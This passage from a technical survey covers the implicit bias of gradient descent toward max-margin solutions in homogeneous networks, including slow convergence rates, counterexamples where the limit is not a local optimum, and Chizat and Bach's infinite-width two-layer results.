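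The exceptions are initialisations with k1 + k2 = 0. If training starts from w1 = 1, w2 = −1 and zero biases, the boundary stays at exactly 0, even though the direction of the weights starts 45 degrees from its limit and approaches it like 1/ln t. A slowly turning direction therefore does not by itself imply a slowly moving boundary, which is why the theorem needs more than the growth rate of the weights.

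Training can also make the boundary worse before improving it. The table shows gradient flow from w1 = 2.8, w2 = −0.2 and zero biases, which initially put the boundary in the best possible place.

| Time t | b2 − b1 | w1 − w2 | Boundary x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 3.3 | 0.081 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 4.1 | 0.188 |
| 27 | 1.08 | 5.1 | 0.214 |
| 10^4 | 1.30 | 10.7 | 0.121 |
| 10^6 | 1.30 | 15.3 | 0.085 |
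| 10^12 | 1.30 | 29.1 | 0.045 |

The second neuron starts with the smaller output, so its gradient is larger and its bias quickly overtakes the first neuron's. For starts like this, with w1 between 2.7 and 3 and w2 between −0.5 and 0, a second theorem shows that the boundary is at least 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)) from 0 for step sizes up to 0.3 and from step 7/η onwards. At ηt = 10^6 the bound is about 0.01, while the true distance in the table is 0.085. Smorodinsky and colleagues point out that standard random initialisation produces such starts with constant probability, but that probability is only about 0.15%.

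### Simulations, and how far the example reaches

They also ran 10,000 simulations with a step size of 0.05, zero biases and normally distributed weights of variance 2. The loss fell below 0.5 in the 2,368 runs that began with w1 positive and w2 negative, about a quarter of the total, as expected. In all of these runs a and c eventually came within 0.001 of each other, and most took no more than a few hundred thousand steps.

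The limiting numerator exceeds 1 in about 10% of successful runs. In those runs, getting within 0.01 of the best boundary needs a denominator of about 100, and so more than 10^43 steps. The simulations stopped once a and c had nearly met, so they test only how quickly the numerator settles. The theorem shows that the denominator grows slowly.

Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since part of a larger network could follow the same dynamics. This is plausible but unproved. Their network has a single KKT direction and one neuron for each training point, whereas in a large network many neurons share many examples.

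How much the delay matters also depends on the precision required. In the table, the input-space margin is never more than about a fifth below the best possible, and the network classifies both points correctly throughout. But a large network's margin can grow much more after the network has fitted the data, as in Lyu and Li's MNIST experiment, where the normalised margin grew about 21-fold.

### Steps scaled by the loss

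For linear classifiers, dividing each step by the current loss speeds up convergence. The gradient shrinks in proportion to the loss, so the division keeps the steps from shrinking with it. Soudry and colleagues cite an early analysis of such steps with an error of order ln t/√t, and later work improved this to 1/t. A further method, which also rescales the weights during training, converges exponentially in t.

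Under gradient flow, dividing the gradient by the loss R changes the speed but not the path. The rescaled flow is gradient ascent on ln(1/R) instead of gradient descent on R. Under this flow, ln(1/R) grows roughly in proportion to time for L = 1, exponentially for L = 2, and faster still for larger L.

The two-neuron network also converges faster. Once each neuron is on only at its own point, a step of η/R raises a + c by exactly 2η, so the denominator of x* grows by η per step. For any η below 2, a and c still approach each other. With η = 0.05 and a numerator of 0.5, the boundary comes within 0.036 of its best position after roughly 280 steps, instead of a million or more. Halving that distance takes about 280 more steps.

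Large steps are riskier earlier in training and in larger networks. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that they can overshoot or permanently switch off ReLU neurons, as happened in the three-weight classifier of the previous section. They also say that accelerated methods may not share gradient flow's implicit bias.

For smooth homogeneous networks, Lyu and Li's theorem allows step sizes to grow roughly in proportion to T, the sum of all previous step sizes. Each step then multiplies T by a constant factor, so the loss falls exponentially and ρ^L grows linearly in the number of steps. The theorem does not give a rate at which the direction converges.

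For ReLU networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. Lyu and Li divided their step size by the loss when training on MNIST, and this raised the normalised margin much further than a constant step size did in the same number of epochs. Ji and Telgarsky also divided their step size by the loss, but shortened any step that would have moved the weights too far.

Adam and Muon are designed to remove the gradient's size from their updates. In Gronich and Vardi's analysis of smooth networks, ln(1/R) grows at least in proportion to the accumulated learning rate. With a learning rate of 1/t, which their theorems allow, the accumulated learning rate is again only about ln t.

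### Networks that stop early

Ordinary training ends long before it reaches any of these limits. The convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a training loss R of about 0.00003 after 4,000 epochs, so ln(1/R) was only about 10.

Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, worked out what such a stopping point means for a simple model, the diagonal linear network. With two layers it is a linear classifier w·x whose coefficients are w_i = u_i² − v_i², and training adjusts the u_i and v_i. All of them start at the same value α, so w starts at zero. Under gradient flow,

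w_i = 2α² sinh(4G_i),

where G_i is the negative gradient with respect to w_i, accumulated over time. While the coefficients are small compared with α², sinh is nearly linear and w behaves like an ordinary linear classifier, heading for the largest Euclidean margin. Once they are much larger than α², they grow exponentially in G_i, which favours a few large coefficients. The eventual limit has the largest margin relative to the sum of their absolute values.

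The coefficients grow in proportion to ln(1/R), so the change begins when ln(1/R) is comparable to α². In a simulation with three training points and α = 100, leaving the first regime required a loss of about 10^(−8,700). Even with α = 1, getting close to the final limit required a loss of about 10^(−434).

Moroshko and colleagues estimate that, with two layers, ln(1/R) must reach about α² e^(1/δ) for the error to fall to δ. Since ln(1/R) grows like ln t, the error shrinks like 1/ln ln t, even more slowly than in the two-neuron example. With three or more layers, ln(1/R) only needs to be polynomial in 1/δ, so depth helps. A smaller α also helps, but training then takes longer to leave the stationary point at zero.

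The infinite-time theorem holds for every α in this model, but after any fixed training time, the network is still in the first regime if α is large enough, and there it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. At moderate values of α and the loss, the simulated classifiers matched neither limit.

One part of the theory still applies directly when training stops early. Under gradient flow, the smoothed margin never decreases in the late phase, so if training stops during that phase, the normalised margin is at least as large as the smoothed margin was when the phase began. This lower bound may be small, and it does not determine the classifier, which can still depend on the scale of the initial weights when training stops.

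## Why the limit need not have the largest margin

Under gradient flow, the weights of a homogeneous network converge in direction, and the limit can be rescaled to a KKT point of the max-margin problem. Neither result determines how large the limiting margin is. The smoothed margin never falls in the late phase, but *Flavors of Margin* (2024), which extends the theory to steepest descent in any norm, points out that it could level off far below the best attainable value. At a KKT point the smallest q_i is 1, so the normalised margin is 1/‖θ‖^L. A limit with a poor margin is therefore a KKT point with a larger norm than the constraints require.

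### When the KKT conditions guarantee an optimum

A KKT point satisfies every constraint q_i ≥ 1 and the stationarity condition

θ = λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_n g_n,

where g_i is the gradient of q_i with respect to the weights. The multipliers λ_i are non-negative, and λ_i is zero unless q_i = 1, a requirement called complementary slackness. Where q_i has a kink, g_i can be any weighted average of the gradients found arbitrarily close by.

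For a linear classifier these conditions guarantee the optimum, and the proof is short. Each q_i is then a linear function of the weights, so g_i·w = q_i(w) for every w. Let ŵ be a KKT point and w any other vector that satisfies the constraints. Then

ŵ·w = λ_1 q_1(w) + … + λ_n q_n(w) ≥ λ_1 + … + λ_n = ŵ·ŵ.

The last step uses complementary slackness. Since ŵ·w is at most ‖ŵ‖‖w‖, the norm of w is at least that of ŵ.

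In a network, g_i is the gradient at θ only, and its inner product with another weight vector θ′ no longer equals q_i(θ′), so the first equality fails and the proof no longer works. The standard way to prove at least local optimality is to check second derivatives as well. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) notes that nobody knows in general when those second-order conditions hold, even for networks without activation functions.

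### Fully connected linear networks reach the optimum

A deep linear network computes f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_1 x, with no activation between the layers. Its output is linear in x but not in the weights, so the max-margin problem is non-convex. The limit is still a global optimum at every depth, provided every layer is fully connected.

Let z = λ_1 y_1 x_1 + … + λ_n y_n x_n. The stationarity condition for layer j is

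W_j = (W_L ⋯ W_{j+1})ᵀ (W_{j−1} ⋯ W_1 z)ᵀ.

The network has a single output, so the right-hand side is a column vector times a row vector, and every layer has rank one. For the first layer, the equation is W_1 = (W_L ⋯ W_2)ᵀ zᵀ. Multiplying both sides by W_L ⋯ W_2 shows that the whole network computes a positive multiple of z·x. Since z is a non-negative combination of the examples at the margin, it satisfies the KKT conditions of the linear problem. That problem is convex, so the network computes the max-margin linear classifier.

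Ji and Telgarsky reached this conclusion in 2020 from directional convergence and alignment. They showed that each normalised layer W_j/‖W_j‖ tends to v_j v_{j−1}ᵀ for some unit vectors v_0, …, v_L, where v_0 is the max-margin direction, so each layer responds to the direction that the previous layer produces. Earlier versions assumed directional convergence and alignment, or required the support vectors to span the input space.

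A network can compute the best linear classifier with larger weights than necessary. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro proved that gradient flow avoids this too. The difference between the squared norms of two consecutive layers stays constant during training, so it becomes negligible as the weights grow, and all layers have the same norm C in the limit. Because the layers are aligned, their product has norm C^L. In any competing network, the product of the layers must also have norm at least C^L, so the product of the layer norms is at least C^L. The sum of the squared layer norms is then at least LC², which the limit attains.

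### Two neurons and two inputs

The guarantee already fails for a two-layer ReLU network with two neurons,

f(x) = a_1 ReLU(u_1·x) + a_2 ReLU(u_2·x).

Vardi and colleagues train the network on the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. At the start, the first neuron is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second is inactive on both.

An inactive neuron has zero gradient, so the second neuron's weights never change. For the first neuron, both inputs increase the vertical coordinate of u_1. Their effects on the horizontal coordinate oppose each other, and the input with the smaller output has the larger effect, so this coordinate moves towards zero. The vertical coordinate and a_1 grow without bound, and the loss tends to zero. Relative to the growing norm, everything else vanishes. Rescaled so that both outputs are 1, the limit is

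u_1 = (0, 2), a_1 = 2, u_2 = (0, 0), a_2 = 0,

with squared norm 8.

Using one neuron per input would require a much smaller norm. A neuron that points along x and has equally large input and output weights produces an output of 1 at x with squared norm 2/‖x‖, which is about 1.94 here. The two inputs point in nearly opposite directions, so each neuron is inactive on the other's input. The total squared norm is about 3.88, and no wider network of this kind can do better. The normalised margin of the limit is 1/8 = 0.125, less than half the best possible value of 0.258.

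The limit is not even a local optimum. The second neuron's contribution is a product of two factors that are both zero at the limit, so its first derivatives vanish there and the stationarity condition for its weights reduces to 0 = 0. Suppose instead that u_2 = (−s, 0) and a_2 = s for some small s > 0. This adds 2s² to the squared norm and s² to the output on the second input. The first neuron can then shrink, which reduces the squared norm by about 4s². The net reduction is about 2s², however small s is.

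The multipliers predict this saving. Adding a small neuron whose input weights point in the unit direction û, with a positive output weight, shortens the weight vector if

λ_1 y_1 ReLU(û·x_1) + … + λ_n y_n ReLU(û·x_n) > 1.

Here both multipliers are 2, and for û = (−1, 0) the sum is 2. A neuron with zero weights satisfies the KKT conditions whatever the value of this sum, so the conditions can hold even when using the neuron would give a larger margin.

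Adding more layers to this example does not give the limit the largest margin. Suppose a third layer passes the output through one more ReLU and multiplies it by a positive weight. The second neuron still receives no gradient, and the limit has squared norm 7.56, although 4.67 is attainable. The normalised margin is again less than half of what the network could achieve.

### How likely the failure is, and how large

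Whether a neuron is active on an input depends only on the direction of its input weights. The two inputs are about 152 degrees apart, so a neuron is active on both for directions in an arc of 28 degrees, or 7.8% of the circle, and inactive on both for directions in an equal arc. If initial directions are uniformly random and output signs are equally likely, the bad start has a probability of about 0.6%, counting both choices of which neuron is inactive. This probability does not depend on the scale of the weights. Vardi and colleagues note that small changes to the inputs do not remove the failure.

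They also point out that the gap grows without bound as the inputs approach opposite directions. For inputs (1, h) and (−1, h) with small h, the limit has squared norm 2/h, while the best solution has squared norm 4/√(1 + h²). At h = 0.01 these are 200 and 4, so the limit's margin is 1/50 of the largest possible. But the arc of bad directions also shrinks. The probability of the bad start is about (h/π)², or 1 in 100,000 at h = 0.01, so a random start rarely leads to the largest gaps in this family of examples.

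### Failures without dead neurons

Vardi and colleagues showed that the limit of a ReLU network can fail to be optimal even when no neuron is at zero, which is how training often ends in practice. Take the four inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), all labelled +1, and four neurons that each start along a different input. The neurons keep these directions during training, and the limit has squared norm 8. Rotating all four slightly in the same direction makes each one active on a neighbouring input too, so smaller weights achieve the same margin. At 45 degrees the squared norm is about 5.66.

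The failure here comes from the kink in the activation function at 0. Each neuron's weight vector is perpendicular to two of the inputs, so its pre-activation on them is exactly 0. The KKT conditions allow any slope between 0 and 1 at that point, and the stationarity equation holds with slope 0. Yet after a small rotation, the margin constraints can be met with a weight vector that is shorter to first order.

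In a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, the limit is a local optimum if no neuron receives a zero input on any training example. The proof fixes which neurons are active on which examples and replaces each neuron's weights by the single vector a_j u_j. The problem is convex in these vectors, and a small enough change to the weights does not alter the activity pattern. Another pattern may still allow a much larger margin, so the limit need not be a global optimum.

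With shared weights, even this guarantee fails. In a small convolutional example, one filter is applied to two patches, (4, 1/√2) and (−4, 1/√2). If training starts symmetrically, the filter stays vertical, where the signal is weak. The limit then has squared norm 2, although weights with squared norm below 0.5 can achieve the same margin.

### What depth adds

With three or more layers, the limit can fail to be a local optimum even without shared weights, dead neurons or kinks. An example is a diagonal network, in which every layer but the last multiplies each coordinate by its own weight and the last layer forms a weighted sum. A network with L layers then computes β·x, where each coefficient β_j is a product of L weights. For a given β_j, the squared norm of these weights is smallest when they have equal magnitude, and it then equals L|β_j|^(2/L).

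For two layers, the minimum sum of squared weights needed to produce a coefficient β_j is proportional to |β_j|. For three or more, it grows more slowly than |β_j|, so putting a fixed total in one coefficient requires a smaller sum than splitting it. For example, the single input (1, 1) with label +1 requires β_1 + β_2 ≥ 1. With two layers, every split of a total of 1 into non-negative coefficients requires a sum of 2. With three layers, an even split requires about 3.78, while a single coefficient requires 3.

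Vardi and colleagues start all the weights at 1. The two coordinates then remain equal throughout training, so the limit splits the weight evenly between them. Shifting weight slightly towards either coordinate reduces the norm, so the limit is not a local optimum. With L layers, its normalised margin is 2^(1−L/2) times the largest possible, a factor of 0.71 for three layers and 1/16 for ten.

This failure depends on an exact tie between the starting weights on the two coordinates. Suppose instead that the three weights on the first coordinate start at 1.01 and the three on the second start at 1. Gradient flow keeps the difference between the reciprocals of the two weights constant, so the second coordinate's weights level off at 101 while the first's grow without bound, and the limit is the global optimum. But the output grows only like ln t, and by the time the first coordinate's weights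 are twice the second's, the training time t has about 500,000 digits. The weights would therefore stay nearly tied for any feasible amount of training.

### Optimality one layer at a time

Vardi and colleagues also consider the weaker goal of minimising the norm of one layer while the others stay fixed at their limiting values. In a linear network of any depth, even one with sparse or shared weights, every layer of the limit is globally optimal in this sense. With the other layers fixed, the output is linear in the remaining weights, so the problem is convex and the KKT conditions suffice. Any improvement must therefore change at least two layers together, as in the diagonal example. For ReLU networks, the example with four inputs rules out even this weaker guarantee, since rotating the neurons changes only the first layer.

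The table summarises Vardi and colleagues' results on the limit of gradient flow once the network has fitted the data. "No zero inputs" means that no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly 0 on any training example at the limit.

| Network | Two layers | Three or more layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear | Global optimum | Global optimum |
| Fully connected, ReLU | Can fail to be a local optimum | Can fail to be a local optimum |
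| Sparse, unshared weights, linear | Can fail to be local; global if every hidden neuron has non-zero input weights | Can fail to be local, even with no zero inputs |
| Unshared weights, ReLU, no zero inputs | Local, not always global | Can fail to be local |
| Shared weights allowed, linear or ReLU, no zero inputs | Can fail to be local | Can fail to be local |
| Each layer separately, linear | Global | Global |
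| Each layer separately, ReLU | Can fail to be local | Can fail to be local |
| Each layer separately, ReLU, no zero inputs | Local, not always global | Local, not always global |

### Do wider networks avoid the problem?

The ReLU counterexamples have two or four neurons, far fewer than real networks, but extra width does not remove the bad KKT points. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem*, split one neuron with weights (a, u) into k neurons with weights (c_i a, c_i u), where the squares of the c_i sum to 1. The split changes neither the network's output nor its norm, and they prove that it turns every KKT point of the narrow network into a KKT point of the wider one. They prove the same for neurons in deep networks. A network that starts in such a split state stays in it under gradient flow.

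A random start almost never produces exact copies of a neuron, so this result shows that bad points exist at every width, but not that training reaches them. With ten neurons, the same failure on the two inputs above would require each neuron to be active on both inputs or on neither, which has a probability of less than 1 in 100 million.

For two-layer squared-ReLU networks with fixed output signs and inputs of length at most 1, Ji and Telgarsky show that the limiting margin is close to the best possible under a covering condition. Without further conditions, they show only that it is the best attainable by changing the neurons' sizes while keeping their directions at their limits. The covering condition requires that, at some time, every neuron is within ε of its final direction and every direction in input space is within ε of some neuron of each sign. The limiting margin is then within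 4ε of the best that an infinitely wide network could attain. For ten-dimensional inputs and ε = 0.1, the condition requires more than seven billion neurons of each sign, and the guarantee is still trivial if the best margin is below 0.4. At infinite width, the limit is globally optimal under further assumptions.

### Do typical starting points avoid it?

Vardi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their constructions assume a specific starting point. The diagonal example needs an exact tie, and the four-neuron example needs every neuron to start exactly on a kink. But a suboptimal local optimum can attract a whole region of starting points. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved this for homogeneous networks of any order in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*. If the weights start with a large enough norm and close enough to a locally optimal direction, gradient flow converges to a nearby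 direction with the same margin.

Training can get stuck in this way even in the two-neuron network. If we add a third input (0, −1), also labelled +1, and start with one neuron pointing straight up and the other straight down, the upward neuron fits the first two inputs and the downward neuron fits the third. This limit is a local optimum with squared norm 10. Tilting the neurons far to opposite sides, so that each fits one upper input and supplies half the output on the third, achieves the same margin with a squared norm of about 4.9.

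Lyu and colleagues also found a setting in which training from small random weights avoids suboptimal KKT points. They study two-layer leaky-ReLU networks, whose activation has a small positive slope for negative inputs. The data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that −x is in the training set with the opposite label whenever x is. Under mild regularity conditions, gradient flow from a small enough random start reaches the global optimum with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), where m is the number of neurons. For ten neurons, this bound is 99.8%. Suboptimal KKT points can exist in this setting too, so the proof has to cover training from the beginning.

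The same paper shows that the result is fragile. Adding three suitable points to any linearly separable data set makes training from small random weights reach a suboptimal margin with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m). One of the points lies far out along the max-margin direction and draws the neurons towards it early in training. The other two share a label and lie in nearly opposite directions, much like (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼). Random initialisation does not prevent this failure, and extra width makes it more likely.

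### Conditions that restore optimality

For two-layer linear networks without shared weights, the limit has the largest margin if it leaves no hidden neuron with zero input weights. The proof again replaces each neuron's weights with the vector a_j u_j, which makes the problem convex. The condition is not necessary, because in a two-layer diagonal network with the single input (1, 2), the largest-margin solution has one neuron at zero.

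Restrictions on the data can also guarantee that the limit has the largest margin. Lyu and colleagues show that every KKT direction is globally optimal for two-layer ReLU networks on orthogonally separable data. In such data, any single training input, used as a weight vector, separates the two classes.

Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, instead change the network, adding a skip connection a_0 x + b_0 whose two parameters do not count towards the norm. They study one-dimensional inputs. If the labels switch at least three times along the line, and the locations of the switches meet a mild condition, every KKT point of the modified network is globally optimal, at any width. The skip connection does not change the set of best classifiers.

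The proof uses the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Reversing a neuron's direction therefore changes the output only by a straight line, which the skip connection can absorb. This makes it possible to shorten the weights with a small move from any suboptimal point.

Without the skip connection, there can still be KKT points that are not optimal. For the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with labels +1, −1, +1 and −1, half the squared norm is 6 at the optimum, but other KKT points have values of 7 and 11. These values exclude the biases from the norm. A similar counterexample exists when the norm includes them, which is the case the theorems on gradient flow cover.

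Drabik and colleagues also trained such networks with Adam and a small penalty on the norm, using 60 random seeds per setting. With the skip connection, the runs that fitted the data reached or came close to the global minimum of the penalised loss. Without the skip connection, the best runs reached the minimum, but the average run typically ended well above it. Suboptimal points are therefore a practical problem for these networks, at least when training includes a penalty.

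The outcome without a penalty is less clear. The skip connection breaks homogeneity, so the theorems of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky do not apply to the improved network. For the network without the skip connection, Drabik and colleagues leave open which KKT points gradient flow selects. They suggest comparing long training runs with their exact optimum, but warn that the weight direction may converge too slowly to make this easy.

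## Infinitely wide two-layer networks

In the previous section, a two-neuron network settled on less than half the best margin because gradient flow could not find the better solution from either neuron's position. A wider network has neurons pointing in more directions. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, took the number of neurons to infinity. They proved that if the initial neurons point in every direction and training converges, it converges to the largest possible margin.

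### A network as a distribution of neurons

Write the weights of neuron j as one vector w_j = (a_j, u_j) and its output as φ(w_j; x) = a_j ReLU(u_j·x). The input x includes a constant 1, which gives each neuron a bias. The network's output is the average over its m neurons,

f(x) = (φ(w_1; x) + … + φ(w_m; x)) / m.

Dividing by m keeps the output finite as m grows. The order of the neurons does not matter, so the network can be described as a collection of m points in the space of neuron weights. As m goes to infinity, this collection becomes a probability distribution and the average over neurons becomes an integral.

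Each neuron is homogeneous of order 2, so if w has norm r and direction v, then φ(w; x) = r² φ(v; x). We call r² the neuron's mass. The network's output depends only on how much mass lies in each direction v. Dividing this distribution of mass by the total mass gives the normalised distribution, which replaces the direction of the weights in the earlier theorems. The smallest y_i f(x_i) computed from the normalised distribution is the normalised margin.

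Chizat and Bach let the weights ascend ln(1/R) instead of descending the loss R, which changes the speed but not the path. They also multiply the gradient by m to offset the division. For the exponential loss, let p_i again be example i's share of the total loss, and let

G(v) = p_1 y_1 φ(v; x_1) + … + p_n y_n φ(v; x_n).

G(v) measures how much a neuron in direction v helps with the examples that currently dominate the loss. Each neuron's direction moves uphill on G, and its mass grows at the relative rate 4G(v), or shrinks where G is negative. The neurons affect one another only through the shares p_i.

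Over any fixed period of training, the weight distribution of a network with m hidden neurons approaches that of the infinitely wide network as m grows. But the known bounds on the difference grow exponentially with training time.

### The variation norm and the kernel norm

The variation norm of a function is the smallest total mass with which a distribution of neurons can represent it. A ReLU neuron's mass a² + ‖u‖² is at least 2|a|‖u‖, with equality when |a| = ‖u‖. The variation norm is therefore twice the smallest possible total of |a|‖u‖. (Some papers leave out the factor of 2.)

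Let γ* be the largest margin that any function of variation norm at most 1 achieves on the training set. This is also the largest normalised margin of a two-layer network of any width. Finding it is a convex problem, because the output is linear in the distribution of mass. By Carathéodory's theorem on convex hulls, n well-chosen neurons are enough to attain γ* on n training examples. A network therefore doesn't need infinite width to represent the best classifier, though the extra width helps training to find it.

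Training only the output layer leads to a different norm. Suppose the input weights u_j are fixed random unit vectors. The network is then linear in the output weights a_j, so Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies, and training maximises the margin relative to the Euclidean norm of those weights. In the infinite-width limit, f(x) is the average of g(u) ReLU(u·x) over all directions u, where g(u) is the output weight in direction u. The kernel norm of f is the smallest possible root mean square of g, while the variation norm uses the mean of |g| instead.

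The two norms differ most for a single neuron. To approximate it, g must concentrate on a small patch of directions. If the patch covers a fraction s of all directions, g must be about 1/s there. The mean of |g| is then 1, but its root mean square is 1/√s, which grows without limit as the patch shrinks. A single neuron therefore has a finite variation norm and an infinite kernel norm. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2021) notes that for d-dimensional inputs the kernel norm is infinite unless the function has at least d/2 derivatives.

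### What the theorem assumes and proves

Chizat and Bach's main theorem makes these assumptions about the network, the loss and the initial weights:

- A neuron's output is homogeneous of order 2 in its weights, and for every neuron there is another with exactly the opposite output.
- On each training input, the output is differentiable in the neuron's weights, with a Lipschitz gradient, and is subanalytic (a regularity condition similar in purpose to definability).
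- The outputs on different training inputs are linearly independent as functions of the neuron's weights, so the network can fit any labels.
- The loss has an exponential tail.
- The initial neurons cover all directions, so every open patch of the sphere contains some mass.

The theorem also assumes that, during training, the normalised distribution converges to a limit, and so does the gradient of ln(1/R) with respect to the network's outputs on the training examples. For the exponential loss, this gradient is the list of shares p_i. If all the assumptions hold, the limiting distribution has margin γ*, the largest possible in variation norm.

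Chizat and Bach proved that if the direction of an infinitely wide network converges, the limit has the best margin, but they did not prove that it converges. Ji and Telgarsky proved convergence for finite networks, where the limit can have a poor margin.

A corollary covers finite networks. Under the same assumptions, the normalised margin of a network with m neurons after training time t approaches γ* as m and t go to infinity, in either order. So if the infinitely wide network converges, a finite network that is wide enough and trained for long enough has a normalised margin as close to γ* as one likes. The corollary gives no estimate of the width or time required.

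This is compatible with the result of Lyu, Wang and colleagues that extra width can make a poor margin more likely, because they fix the width first and then take the initial weights small enough. Finitely many small neurons can all turn towards a few directions before their mass has grown much, leaving no neurons in the other directions. Lyu, Wang and colleagues also use leaky-ReLU networks, which do not satisfy the differentiability assumption.

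### Why covering all directions excludes bad limits

By convex duality, a normalised distribution attains the best margin γ* exactly when there are shares p_i for which all the mass lies where G is largest and only examples at the margin have a positive share. The second condition holds in the limit because the exponential loss concentrates on the examples with the smallest margin as the outputs grow. The first condition can fail at a bad KKT point, where G may be larger in some direction that has no mass.

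Suppose the shares have nearly converged, so G has nearly stopped changing. Let G_max be its largest value, and take the region of directions where G is within a small distance of G_max. Chizat and Bach choose this distance so that G has a non-zero slope everywhere on the region's boundary. Neurons move towards higher G, so none can leave the region. The mass inside grows at a relative rate close to 4G_max, while the mass where G is clearly lower grows at a clearly lower rate, so the share of mass outside the region tends to zero. Repeating the argument with smaller regions shows that all the limiting mass lies where G equals G_max.

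This argument only requires the region to contain some mass when G settles. It does, because the neurons' directions follow a smooth, invertible map of the sphere to itself, which cannot empty any patch in finite time.

The earlier example with inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1, illustrates the argument. It does not meet all the assumptions, because it has no biases and uses ReLU. For neurons with |a| = ‖u‖, while both inputs have a share of ½, G is 0.125 if the input weights point straight up and 0.258 if they point along either input. The neurons' masses then grow at rates of 0.5 and 1.03 respectively. If neurons along the two inputs, which the two-neuron network lacked, start with one millionth of the upward neurons' mass, they catch up at about t = 26.

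The initial weights must cover all directions because training only moves existing neurons and cannot add new ones. For example, if all the neurons start with identical weights, they remain identical, and the network never becomes more expressive than a single neuron.

Chizat and Bach note that the proof relies on homogeneity of order 2, for which a neuron's relative growth rate depends only on its direction. For neurons of order L, the rate would be proportional to r^(L−2), where r is the neuron's norm, so if L were above 2, a large neuron in a mediocre direction could outgrow a small neuron in the best one.

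### Why the finite-width convergence proof does not transfer

Normalised distributions form a compact set, so there is always at least one limit point. Chizat and Bach's convergence assumption amounts to assuming there is only one. Ji and Telgarsky proved that there is only one at finite width using definability, a property of sets in finite-dimensional spaces. Describing an arbitrary distribution of neurons takes infinitely many numbers, and nobody has shown that the definability argument extends to that setting.

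Convergence at finite width does not establish convergence at infinite width. For squared ReLU, the direction converges at every finite width m, but the desingularising function Ψ depends on m, so the resulting bound on the path length could grow without limit as m increases. Finite networks also approximate the infinite one only over bounded periods of training. The direction may therefore converge in every finite network but not in the infinitely wide one.

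### The difficulty with ReLU

The theorem covers squared-ReLU neurons with fixed output signs but not ordinary ReLU neurons, which have kinks in weight space where u = 0 and where u·x = 0 for some training input x. Chizat and Bach therefore prove a separate theorem for ReLU. They avoid the kink at u = 0 by starting every neuron with |a| = ‖u‖. Gradient flow preserves this equality, and the neurons stay away from zero.

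To avoid the second kink, they replace the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs, such as the training set with a little noise added. Only a negligible fraction of the inputs then lies exactly on any neuron's kink, so G is differentiable at every finite time.

The limit is still a problem because the ReLU theorem assumes that G and its gradient both converge uniformly, and that the limiting G satisfies a further regularity condition. But late in training, the loss concentrates on the inputs with the smallest margin. If these are finitely many isolated points, the limiting G has kinks again and the gradient of G cannot converge uniformly. Chizat and Bach call the assumption "arguably too strong" and present the theorem as a first step.

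### The covering condition at finite width

Ji and Telgarsky prove that, under the covering condition from the previous section, a finite-width squared-ReLU network ends up with a margin within 4ε of γ*.

The 4ε loss in margin can be derived by moving each neuron of the best infinitely wide network to the final direction of a nearby neuron in the finite network. That nearby neuron is within ε when the covering condition holds and travels at most ε afterwards, so each neuron is moved by at most 2ε. For an input of length at most 1, moving a unit squared-ReLU neuron by a distance z changes its output by at most 2z, so the margin falls by at most 4ε. Training does at least as well as this modified network, because its limit distributes the mass optimally among the final directions.

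The condition also implies that the final directions come within 2ε of every point on the sphere. This is hard to satisfy, because trained neurons often gather in a few directions. Bach and Chizat trained two-layer ReLU networks with the square loss to reproduce the output of a network of four neurons. With 100 or 1,000 neurons, all the learned neurons converged to the directions of those four. Chizat and Bach's infinite-width theorem allows such clustering because it requires the initial directions, but not the final ones, to cover the sphere.

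In another of Bach and Chizat's experiments, the inputs had 100 dimensions and the target network had ten neurons. Over 30 runs at each width, the fraction of runs that reached a near-zero error rose quickly towards 1 as the width increased beyond ten. In this example, training needed far fewer neurons than the billions that the covering condition can require.

### Rates when the directions are fixed

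No convergence rate is known when both layers are trained, even in continuous time and at infinite width. Chizat and Bach obtained rates for two simpler forms of training, both with finite steps and the exponential loss.

In the first, each neuron keeps its initial direction and only its size changes. The problem is then convex in the masses. A step of size η multiplies neuron j's mass by about e^(4ηG(v_j)), so after normalisation the method is close to mirror ascent, a standard algorithm for optimising over proportions. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the best margin found in the first t steps is within order ln t/√t of the largest margin the fixed directions allow.

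For m neurons whose unit outputs are at most 1 in size, the main part of the error bound is

(8 ln m + ln t + 1)/√t.

With 1,000 neurons, this term is 0.65 after 10,000 steps and 0.07 after a million. The bound has another term of order 1/√t, whose constant grows without limit as the best available margin approaches zero. This method and the next both ascend ln(1/R), which means dividing each step by the loss, so their rates are not comparable with the logarithmic rates for constant steps on the loss itself.

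The second form trains only the output layer. With larger steps, the error falls like 1/√t.

| What training changes | Norm for the limiting margin | Error in the margin after t steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers | Variation norm, if training converges | No known rate |
| Sizes of neurons with fixed directions | Variation norm, using only those directions | Order ln t/√t |
| Output layer only | Kernel norm | Order 1/√t |

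A few neurons can approximate many functions of small variation norm if training can choose the neurons' directions. If the directions are fixed in advance, the number of neurons required can grow exponentially with the input dimension. Random neurons can approximate functions of small kernel norm more easily, typically with about 1/ε² neurons for an error of ε, but far fewer functions have a small kernel norm.

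### A bound on test error

Chizat and Bach's generalisation theorem applies to data whose labels depend on only a few directions in input space. For any k-dimensional subspace, we can project onto it all the inputs that the data distribution can produce and measure the smallest distance between two points with opposite labels. Let Δ_k be the largest value of this distance over all k-dimensional subspaces, and let S be an upper bound on the length of the inputs.

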